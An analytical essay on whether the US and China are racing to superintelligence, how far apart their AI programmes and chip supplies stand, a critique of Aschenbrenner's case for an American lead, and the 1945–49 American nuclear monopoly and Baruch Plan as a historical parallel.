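# The race to superintelligence between democratic and authoritarian states, and whether an authoritarian winner would show restraint

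## The question, and how the American and Chinese programmes stand in December 2026

The United States and China have the world's most capable AI companies, and since about 2017 many American politicians, executives and researchers have described the two countries as being in a race. In the strongest version of this claim, they are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A single such system would outdo the best cryptographers at cryptography and the best generals at planning a campaign. Proponents argue that somebody will build superintelligence and that whoever does so first could dominate everyone else, so a democracy should be first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this argument in 2024.

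There are three questions here, and people often answer them in one breath:

1. Would the first state with superintelligence gain a decisive advantage over all others?
2. Would an authoritarian state with such an advantage restrain itself abroad?
3. Do the answers justify racing?

If the answer to the first question is no, the second matters much less, because the winner would still face rivals able to hit back. A pessimistic answer to the second does not settle the third, because racing might make a disastrous accident more likely or frighten the other side into attacking, and it would make little sense if the other side were not racing.

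### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches skilled humans at almost every intellectual task, so one system could do both a firm's accounting and its engineering. People who expect superintelligence soon after AGI usually have in mind an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. If one generation of models cut the time needed to build the next from a year to six months, and that next generation cut it to three, a small early lead could become very large.

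American official documents now use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, including the systems that exist today. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump's reason was that "artificial" sounds fake. The race argument uses the term in its older, narrower sense.

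A decisive advantage is a military or technological lead large enough for a state to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. A state might meet this demanding standard if it could find and disable all of its enemies' missile submarines at once. Better drones and a richer economy would not be enough, since its enemies could still destroy its cities.

Two ideas from the study of war also matter. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. In a preventive war, a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is often cited as an example because the Bush administration argued that waiting would mean facing a better-armed Saddam Hussein.

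Saddam's Iraq was also a personalist dictatorship, a regime in which one leader decides and no party or army body can remove him. In a party dictatorship, the ruling party's elite can constrain or replace the leader, as the Soviet leadership did when it removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. China has the institutions of a party dictatorship, but its legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018 and Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far the elite could still stop him.

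### What is democratic or authoritarian about the programmes

Sweden's V-Dem Institute, which scores political institutions around the world, classes China as a closed autocracy, the lowest of its four categories. It long classed the United States as a liberal democracy, the highest, but its *Democracy Report 2026* moved the country down one step, to electoral democracy. Freedom House, which publishes a rival index from the United States, still rates the United States "Free" and China "Not Free". The two countries remain very far apart, but V-Dem's top two categories differ mainly in how well courts and legislatures check the executive, and one would want to rely on those checks if an American president controlled a superintelligence.

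Companies rather than government departments do most of the work in both countries: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot AI in China. "Democratic" and "authoritarian" describe who could direct these companies or take over their work, and who could object, rather than how the companies are run. In China hardly anyone could object in public. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) explains that the constitution rules out any challenge to the Communist Party's monopoly on power, and that the authorities suppress independent organising of any kind.

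The American government can also give AI companies orders. On 12 June 2026 an export order required Anthropic to stop serving its Claude Fable 5 model to foreign nationals. According to a letter by Mozilla's technology chief, summarised in @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), the company could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off everybody, including Americans. But an American company can challenge such an order in court, and voters can remove the government that issued it.

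### How far ahead the American models are

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The best American models are closed and available only through their developers. Most published measurements therefore compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons currently give similar results, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese one.

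*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model is released. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The measure also excludes models that laboratories have built but not released.

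Other general measures give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. In Mozilla's fit, open models were also improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

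The measured gap depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months when the test questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If so, the private figure is closer to the truth.

Cybersecurity is the capability that bears most directly on military power. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. By October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months by comparing Zhipu's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, which reports that comparison, suggests that the overall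 gap could widen to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to American chips and models. It also cites an index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, though a recent change in the index's method accounts for part of that difference.

Trump's figure is far larger. "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," the president said after the September summit, adding that some people say two, CBS News reported. He was explaining why the United States should not open its technology to China, and gave no basis for the number. Unreleased American models could account for some of the difference. Still, in May Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had put the existing lead at "at least several months", and described a lead of 12 to 24 months as something the United States might secure by 2028 if it tightened its policies. The paper argues for a large American lead,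 so Anthropic had no motive to understate the existing one.

A lead of three to nine months is short by the standards of military technology. Ordinarily, it means that China reaches each level of capability a few months after America. It would matter much more in an intelligence explosion, when those few months might separate two quite different levels of capability.

### Chips, and the controls on them

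The gap in compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is much larger. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis of the two firms' plans that Anthropic cites. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and lobbies for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in the figure. But the chips' specifications also show a large gap. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs at most 2 quadrillion operations a second, and Nvidia's Rubin 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the type of work.

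The 4% figure compares two manufacturers rather than the two countries. The American total also includes chips made by Google and Amazon, and the Chinese total includes the many Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, rented and reportedly smuggled. Those Nvidia chips help explain how Chinese laboratories stay only months behind with so little domestic hardware. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, may also help explain it. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a large scale, and several of the laboratories deny it.

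The United States uses export controls to try to turn its advantage in chips into a lasting advantage in models. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. At first, its default was to refuse applications. Trump relaxed this in December 2025 for the H200, an Nvidia chip now two generations old, and from January 2026 BIS judged applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred.

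Chinese companies could still rent chips that they could not legally import, for example by paying a data centre in Malaysia for time on them. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing time was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or some twenty other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) calculates that this amount equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The threshold applies to linked data centres as a whole, so operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer over several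 sites. The rule took effect on 19 November and gave data centres that already serve such customers 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also extended licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned recipients.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*). In the same week, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping even the permitted chips to China, but did not explain why. It is too early to see the effect in the models. If AI takes over more of AI research, a shortage of chips should hurt more than it has so far, because a laboratory's researchers would then mostly be models running on chips.

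### Whether Beijing is racing

China's published plans do not suggest that its government is racing to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative is about spreading AI through industry, and its pressing concerns are economic growth and an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity in the party newspaper. Those technologies enrich whoever uses them widely, and nobody won a race by developing them first.

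A government's conduct is better evidence than its stated plans, because a government with a secret crash programme would be unlikely to announce it. A serious state-led attempt at superintelligence would need an enormous concentration of chips, and Transformer reports no concerted move to pool the country's computing power. I think the most telling evidence would be how a government treats scarce chips it could legally obtain.

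Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to push its companies towards domestic processors, and around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026 awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express. Beijing would have let them in if it expected the next year or two to decide the race, so the restriction suggests that it wants secure supplies for a long contest.

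The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they aim to build AGI, but they have far less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think true AGI needs a body that can act on the physical world.

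Anthropic reads the Chinese record differently, pointing to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors and to military planners who hope AI will let their forces overtake America's. The Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This evidence shows that China wants to be a leading AI power and to use AI in war, but not that Beijing expects a single breakthrough to decide the contest. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

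*America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) describes the Americans as sprinting and the Chinese as running a marathon, and adds that Beijing has no intention of slowing down to calm American fears. This description fits the evidence fairly well, but the evidence cannot show how much of the Chinese approach is a choice. China is short of advanced chips, so it has good reason to concentrate on using AI widely. It might behave differently if it had more chips or came to believe that superintelligence was close.

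### Who promoted the race

The idea of a race with China is firmly established in Washington, and Transformer argues that technology companies sold it there. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that regulation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing said much the same in 2024, on a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for. OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules.

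The companies disagree about what winning would require. Anthropic wants fewer American chips to reach China, while Nvidia long argued that America wins by selling them there. Each position suits the company's business, which is a reason to check both companies' claims about China against other evidence, but not a reason to think the claims are false. Transformer accepts that some of the people making them sincerely believe them.

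Describing AI development as a race can also affect how it proceeds. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, while American and Chinese researchers were meeting at a conference in Shanghai. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant at the conference said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

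## Aschenbrenner's argument that the free world must win

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI much smarter than themselves. In June 2024, after leaving the company, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he expects AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. He argues for racing China in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made a related case for democracies to lead in AI.

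### The steps of the argument

The chapter's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. Billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years.
2. Nuclear weapons would not protect the loser. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.
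3. China could still win. It builds power stations much faster than America does, and it could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model, from poorly guarded American laboratories.
4. A dictator with superintelligence could impose his will abroad and make his rule at home permanent. Robot soldiers and police would never mutiny, and loyal AIs could check every citizen for dissent.
5. The record of such dictators is bad, so nobody should count on their restraint.
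6. A close race would be dangerous in itself. With a lead of two years, America could afford to spend six months making its systems safe. With a lead of two months, it would have to rush.
7. A treaty to slow down would not hold, because either side could win by secretly breaking it.
8. America and its allies should therefore build a long lead. Once they are clearly going to win, they should offer China a deal. They would leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of weapons.

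### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the first step is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. By his account, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and at least matched the coalition in numbers. Attackers normally need three to five times as many troops as defenders in such a position, yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

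If superintelligence compresses a century of progress into a decade, each year of lead is worth about ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years would recreate the gap of 1991. At that rate, the present American lead of three to nine months would be worth between two and a half and seven and a half years, well short of that gap. Aschenbrenner also thinks that in an intelligence explosion even a few months might be enough, because superhuman hacking alone could shut down an enemy's forces. He is less sure of this argument. In Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), published with the essays, he expressed "some uncertainty" about how easily the advantage would come, and was confident only about a case with two years of lead and a large robot industry.

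His figures for the coalition's losses are accurate. About half of the 292 dead were killed in accidents or died from other causes unrelated to enemy action. The American army's modern Abrams tanks did even better than his total suggests. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), the army lost nine of them, seven to American fire and two that it destroyed to keep the Iraqis from capturing them.

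The Iraqi figures are much weaker. Mueller (1995) points out in *The Perfect Enemy* that Iraq's army ranked sixth in the world at best. The Pentagon believed that 545,000 Iraqi troops were in the area when the war began, but a later survey for the US Air Force found no more than 336,000. Desertion and six weeks of bombing then reduced that number further. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) puts 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqis against about 540,000 coalition ground troops when the ground attack started. A congressional report estimated that perhaps 183,000 Iraqis faced roughly 700,000 allied troops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Iraq Troop Strength Overestimated* (1992). On these estimates, the coalition outnumbered the Iraqis by 2.5 to 4 times, close to the advantage that Aschenbrenner says attackers normally need.

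Nobody knows how many Iraqis died. *The Wages of War* (Conetta, 2003) estimates 20,000 to 26,000 military deaths, at the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range. Mueller thinks the number was probably no more than a few thousand, partly because American forces reported burying only 577 Iraqi soldiers. He also counts 86,743 prisoners, very few of them wounded, which is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's "hundreds of thousands" wounded or captured.

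Numbers do not explain the result either, because the coalition also won easily where it did not outnumber the Iraqis. At the battle of 73 Easting, nine American tanks and twelve lighter armoured vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis there belonged to the Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's best troops, and they fought back. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) attributes the outcome to the interaction of American technology and Iraqi mistakes. The Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away across the flat desert, and American shells went straight through them. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force, so many crews were probably outside their tanks when the attack began.

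Two comparisons support this explanation. The US Marines had tanks from the 1960s without the army's thermal sights, and they lost fewer tanks than the army did. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, a well-drilled force simulating Soviet-made tanks like Iraq's almost always beats American units with the newest American tanks. Biddle concludes that, despite the coalition's technology, its casualties against a competent defender would probably have reached or exceeded the pre-war forecasts.

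This weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it, because Biddle also thinks Iraq's mistakes would have hurt it far less against older weapons, and a superintelligence might supply the skill as well as the weapons. But on his account, the value of a lead depends on how well the other side fights, which is hard to judge beforehand. The best published forecast of coalition casualties was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. A state with superintelligence might also not know whether its advantage was decisive until it attacked.

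The Gulf War provides no evidence for the second step, that superintelligence would beat a nuclear deterrent, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. For this step Aschenbrenner cites missile defence, including an Iranian attack on Israel in 2024 in which the defenders stopped "99%" of about 300 missiles. Later interception rates were lower. Israel intercepted 86% of Iran's ballistic missiles in June 2025, according to Israeli figures reported by FDD (2025). In the 2026 war it stopped 92% of more than 400, according to The American Israelite's *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* (2026). More than 30 missiles still got through, which a country can survive if the warheads are conventional, but 30 nuclear warheads could destroy its largest cities. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to improve these odds enormously and to destroy most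 missiles before launch. He may be right, but his forecast depends on inventions that nobody has made, so no past war can confirm it.

### His forecasts about China

Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up by outbuilding America and stealing its algorithms. He thought the chips China could already make were good enough, with Huawei's best offering a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's for the money. He saw "a very reasonable chance" that China could make them on a large scale within a few years. So far it has not, and Huawei's output remains a small fraction of Nvidia's. He also expected electricity to limit the largest projects more than chips would, which would have favoured China. Chips have limited Chinese companies more than electricity has.

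His more general forecast, that China could be competitive, looks more accurate. In 2024 he judged Chinese models to be at best equal to those of America's second-tier laboratories, and noted that one of the strongest had matched GPT-4 more than a year late. The lag is now well under a year.

The forecast about algorithms is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner thought that American secrets, if kept, might soon be worth as much as a cluster of chips 10 or even 100 times larger. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier with little compute, which they could hardly have done if they had also lacked methods that valuable. The secrets may have leaked, or Chinese researchers may have found good methods of their own. They may also have used distillation, as Anthropic alleges, which would not have required breaking into American laboratories' systems.

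He also advised Americans to assume "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". So far there is little sign of one.

### What his evidence says about restraint

Aschenbrenner is less certain about whether China would restrain itself after winning than his conclusion suggests. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), he writes in *Situational Awareness*. He concedes that even with superintelligence the party might "behave responsibly on the international stage". But he finds the history of similar dictators discouraging and does not want to take the risk.

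Most of the evidence he then lists is about repression at home. It includes the party's reverence for Mao, whose victims are estimated at 40 to 80 million, and the detention of a million Uyghurs. He adds the crushing of Hong Kong, mass surveillance, the censorship of text messages and Xi Jinping's indefinite hold on power. One item, police pressure on the families of students who protest overseas, reaches slightly beyond China's borders. Only the threat to take Taiwan by force and the wish for a China-centred world order directly concern foreign policy. Both are aims, and the list includes no war that China has fought.

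The list is good evidence for the fear of lock-in, in which a ruler becomes practically impossible to remove. A government that already reads its citizens' messages would presumably use a perfect lie detector. It is less clear what the list implies about conduct abroad. A regime that kills its own people may be just as ruthless with foreigners, especially if nobody can restrain the leader. Or it may be brutal at home because it fears losing power, and avoid risky wars for the same reason. On this question, Aschenbrenner adds only that tyranny twice threatened the world in the twentieth century. Choosing between these possibilities would require evidence of what dictatorships did when they were strong.

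If losing carried even a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, that would justify great efforts to win. But Aschenbrenner thinks that racing could also end in catastrophe, so the size of each risk matters, and he does not estimate either.

The same doubts apply to an American winner, though less strongly. Aschenbrenner writes that "anyone" would struggle to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition with superintelligence. He says he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. Patel suggested that a president might abuse the technology as badly as a company boss. Aschenbrenner answered that American checks and balances had survived more than 200 years of new technology, including weapons that could kill every civilian in the country. Patel replied that those checks and balances had nearly failed several times.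 V-Dem's recent downgrade of American democracy also weakens Aschenbrenner's answer slightly.

### The lead, the treaty and the deal

The case for a long lead depends on what the leading country does with it. In Aschenbrenner's plan, America "cashes in" part of its lead for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months or by moving much of its compute to safety research. He told Patel that the officials in charge might not make that choice, though he had some faith in the normal workings of a liberal society. America's present lead is also closer to the two months he considers dangerous than to the two years he considers comfortable.

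He objects to a treaty by analogy with nuclear arms control. The superpowers could safely cut their arsenals from about 60,000 warheads to 10,000, because a country that secretly built another 10,000 would still have faced destruction. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first country to build one could threaten all the others. He thinks a pause just short of superintelligence would resemble the second case, since a country that cheated and got three months ahead would win.

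Patel pointed out that missiles can hide in submarines, but a data centre that draws 100 gigawatts is visible from space and cannot move. The other side could watch it and, if necessary, destroy it with a cruise missile. Aschenbrenner agreed that data centres would be vulnerable and called this a further danger, because the losing side would be tempted to strike first. That is a fair worry, but it does not explain why monitoring would fail. His objection also assumes that a lead of a few months would be decisive. If the winner needed two years and a robot industry to turn its lead into military power, the others would have more time to notice and respond.

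The final deal has a problem with trust. As Aschenbrenner described it to Patel, America would tell China, "We're not going to use superintelligence against you." China could run its own affairs and would receive a share of the benefits, along with a fixed ratio of compute. He compares the arrangement to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. But by the time America made this promise, it would be strong enough to break it without consequences. Aschenbrenner refuses to rely on China's restraint if China held the same power. When Patel doubted that the promise would be credible, he replied, "You'll have AIs to help you enforce stuff," and the conversation moved on. If AIs could hold an America that strong to its word, it is not obvious why they could not enforce a treaty between two rivals of similar strength.

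Aschenbrenner could answer that China would not need to trust America, because once it had lost, it would accept the deal as better than the alternative. He could add that foreigners can follow what Congress, the courts and the press do, which makes an American promise easier to check than a Chinese one. The first answer works only after America has won. Before that, China would be deciding whether to let America pull ahead, and it would have to guess how America would behave afterwards. If it expected America to break its promise, it would have reason to attack while it still could. *The AI guys meet national security*, a critical essay from June 2024, similarly argues that the immunity to nuclear attack he claims the winner would have seems to invite a first strike. The essay also objects that he treats the two countries as implacable enemies from the start.

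### Whether the race creates itself

Another objection, raised by the political commentator Richard Hanania in a response to *Situational Awareness*, is that the United States could provoke the Chinese effort it wants to beat by racing so loudly. Hanania doubts that the Chinese state rationally seeks out every source of power. He argues that, like other governments, it often copies what its peers treat as normal, and that it has often taken its ideas from the West, including communism and the fears of overpopulation behind the one-child policy.

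Hanania's best example is gene editing. After He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies, Western ethicists protested and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Some Western enthusiasts had predicted that China, free of Christian scruples, would soon breed a generation of geniuses. Hanania thinks China might have seen the technology differently if Western governments had spent twenty years calling it a matter of national security. Hanania's worry, therefore, is that Washington rather than Xi will be persuaded by Aschenbrenner, and that Beijing will then imitate Washington.

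The Gulf War provides some support. China's military took from it the idea of a "revolution in military affairs", which American defense analysts had promoted, according to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018). Aschenbrenner relies on much the same reading of the war, which Biddle disputes. Still, the Chinese officers were also reacting to the war itself, and would have studied it whatever the Americans wrote.

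Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to notice AI once it earns enormous revenues, starts to replace software engineers and fills trillion-dollar data centres. He admitted to Patel that publishing his argument was "a tough trade-off" and that people in China would read it. But he thought the secret was already out, and that Americans could not prepare for a danger they had never heard of. He also said he was very unsure how seriously China was taking AGI. Hanania answers that if superintelligence is only two or three years away, China may notice too late to compete, so there is no reason to alert it early.

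Events since 2024 do not fit either prediction well. American companies have built quickly and in public, and the White House has openly called AI a race, yet Beijing has not visibly begun a crash programme. The complaint at the Shanghai conference about the White House's plan is some evidence for a milder form of the objection, which is that American talk may make Chinese developers less careful even if it does not make the Chinese government race.

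The objection also applies more to some of Aschenbrenner's proposals than to others. Hanania supports better security at American laboratories, as long as it comes without a public campaign about beating China. Preventing the theft of model weights protects whatever lead America has and gives Beijing far less cause for alarm than a declared plan to win.

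## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. The period is the closest thing in history to an experiment in how a democracy behaves when it alone has a revolutionary weapon.

American bombers destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later, killing roughly 110,000 people at once and tens of thousands more over the following months. A democracy had used the atomic bomb within four weeks of first testing it, on an enemy that had no such weapon and could no longer reach American cities. Japan had started the war, and American bombers had already been burning Japanese cities for months. Historians still argue about whether the atomic attacks were needed to end the war. On 10 August President Truman ordered that there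 be no more of them without his express approval. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, Truman told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

### How many bombs America had

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official counts. Higher estimates still circulate, including those in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of American statistics.

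| Year | Official count | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

In the spring of 1947, the U.S. government probably had the parts for about seven atomic bombs but had not fully assembled any of them.

Hardly anyone knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon, who wrote most of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Voters therefore had to judge how their government was using its lead without knowing how large that lead was.

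Meanwhile, America sent its army home. Soldiers and their families demanded it, and many people thought the bomb made a large army unnecessary. According to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress, the army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946. A government that meant to impose its will on the world would have kept more soldiers.

### The war plans and Berlin

The military planned around these shortages. In the official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, Condit (1996) blames a budget-conscious president and Congress for a strategy that gave up Western Europe and eastern Asia at the start of a general war. Bombers would then attack the Soviet Union with atomic weapons. The TROJAN plan called for strikes on 70 cities in about 30 days.

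In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed what the planned atomic offensive against the Soviet Union would achieve if every bomb reached its target. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues) estimated that it would cause up to 2.7 million deaths and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and predicted that most of its citizens would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe and the Middle East, although it would later run short of fuel. The committee still wanted the bombs used early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast.

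Stalin tested the monopoly in June 1948, when Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin. America and Britain supplied the city by air for almost a year. American officers prepared plans to reopen the roads, but Truman never ordered a convoy to force its way through. He sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

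The monopoly did not stop Stalin from starting a dangerous confrontation, though it may have helped to dissuade him from shooting down the transport planes. The congressional study calls the bomb "unusable" as a means of influencing events in these years, when communists took power in Czechoslovakia, Hungary and China. That is probably too strong, because nobody can know what Stalin would have tried if America had not had the bomb.

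### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee led by Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, to study how countries could jointly control atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, and their leading physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

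In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to catch cheats would be inadequate. Making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involve much of the same work, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended. Guarding one uranium-separation plant against theft would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual staff as well as instruments and accounts. Governments would still suspect one another, which would give each a reason to start a secret programme.

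The consultants therefore proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, run the plants that turned it into bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run small research reactors, but any national plant that could make bomb material would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. This rule would make inspection much easier. The scheme depended on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium.

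The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other governments would have warning and plants of their own with which to respond.

### Baruch's version, and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he named five offences:

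1. possessing or using a bomb;
2. possessing or separating material suitable for one;
3. seizing the Authority's property;
4. interfering with its work;
5. running a dangerous project without its licence.

Baruch left negotiators to set the penalties, but wanted them as immediate and certain as possible. Under his plan, no country could use its UN Security Council veto to protect itself. He reasoned that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be little time for debate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

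The order of the steps mattered as much as the penalties. The Authority would begin by surveying and taking control of uranium everywhere, including in the Soviet Union. America would wait until the whole system was working to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, excerpted by Atomic Archive, had presented this as an advantage because America would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down halfway.

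Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Only America had such weapons at the time. Each government would then pass its own laws against violations, and the veto would remain. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that in July Gromyko called the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated".

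Moscow had understandable reasons to refuse Baruch's plan. It would have had to open its territory to foreigners and give up its veto in a UN where America had far more friends, while America kept its bombs for an unspecified period. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. Washington had equally understandable reasons to refuse Gromyko's plan, which would have required it to destroy its main counterweight to the Soviet army in return for a promise that nobody could check.

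The Soviet position softened that autumn. A scientific adviser warned Molotov that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether, according to documents from Stalin's papers that the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December, the UN's atomic commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further in the Security Council, and the talks continued without agreement until November 1949.

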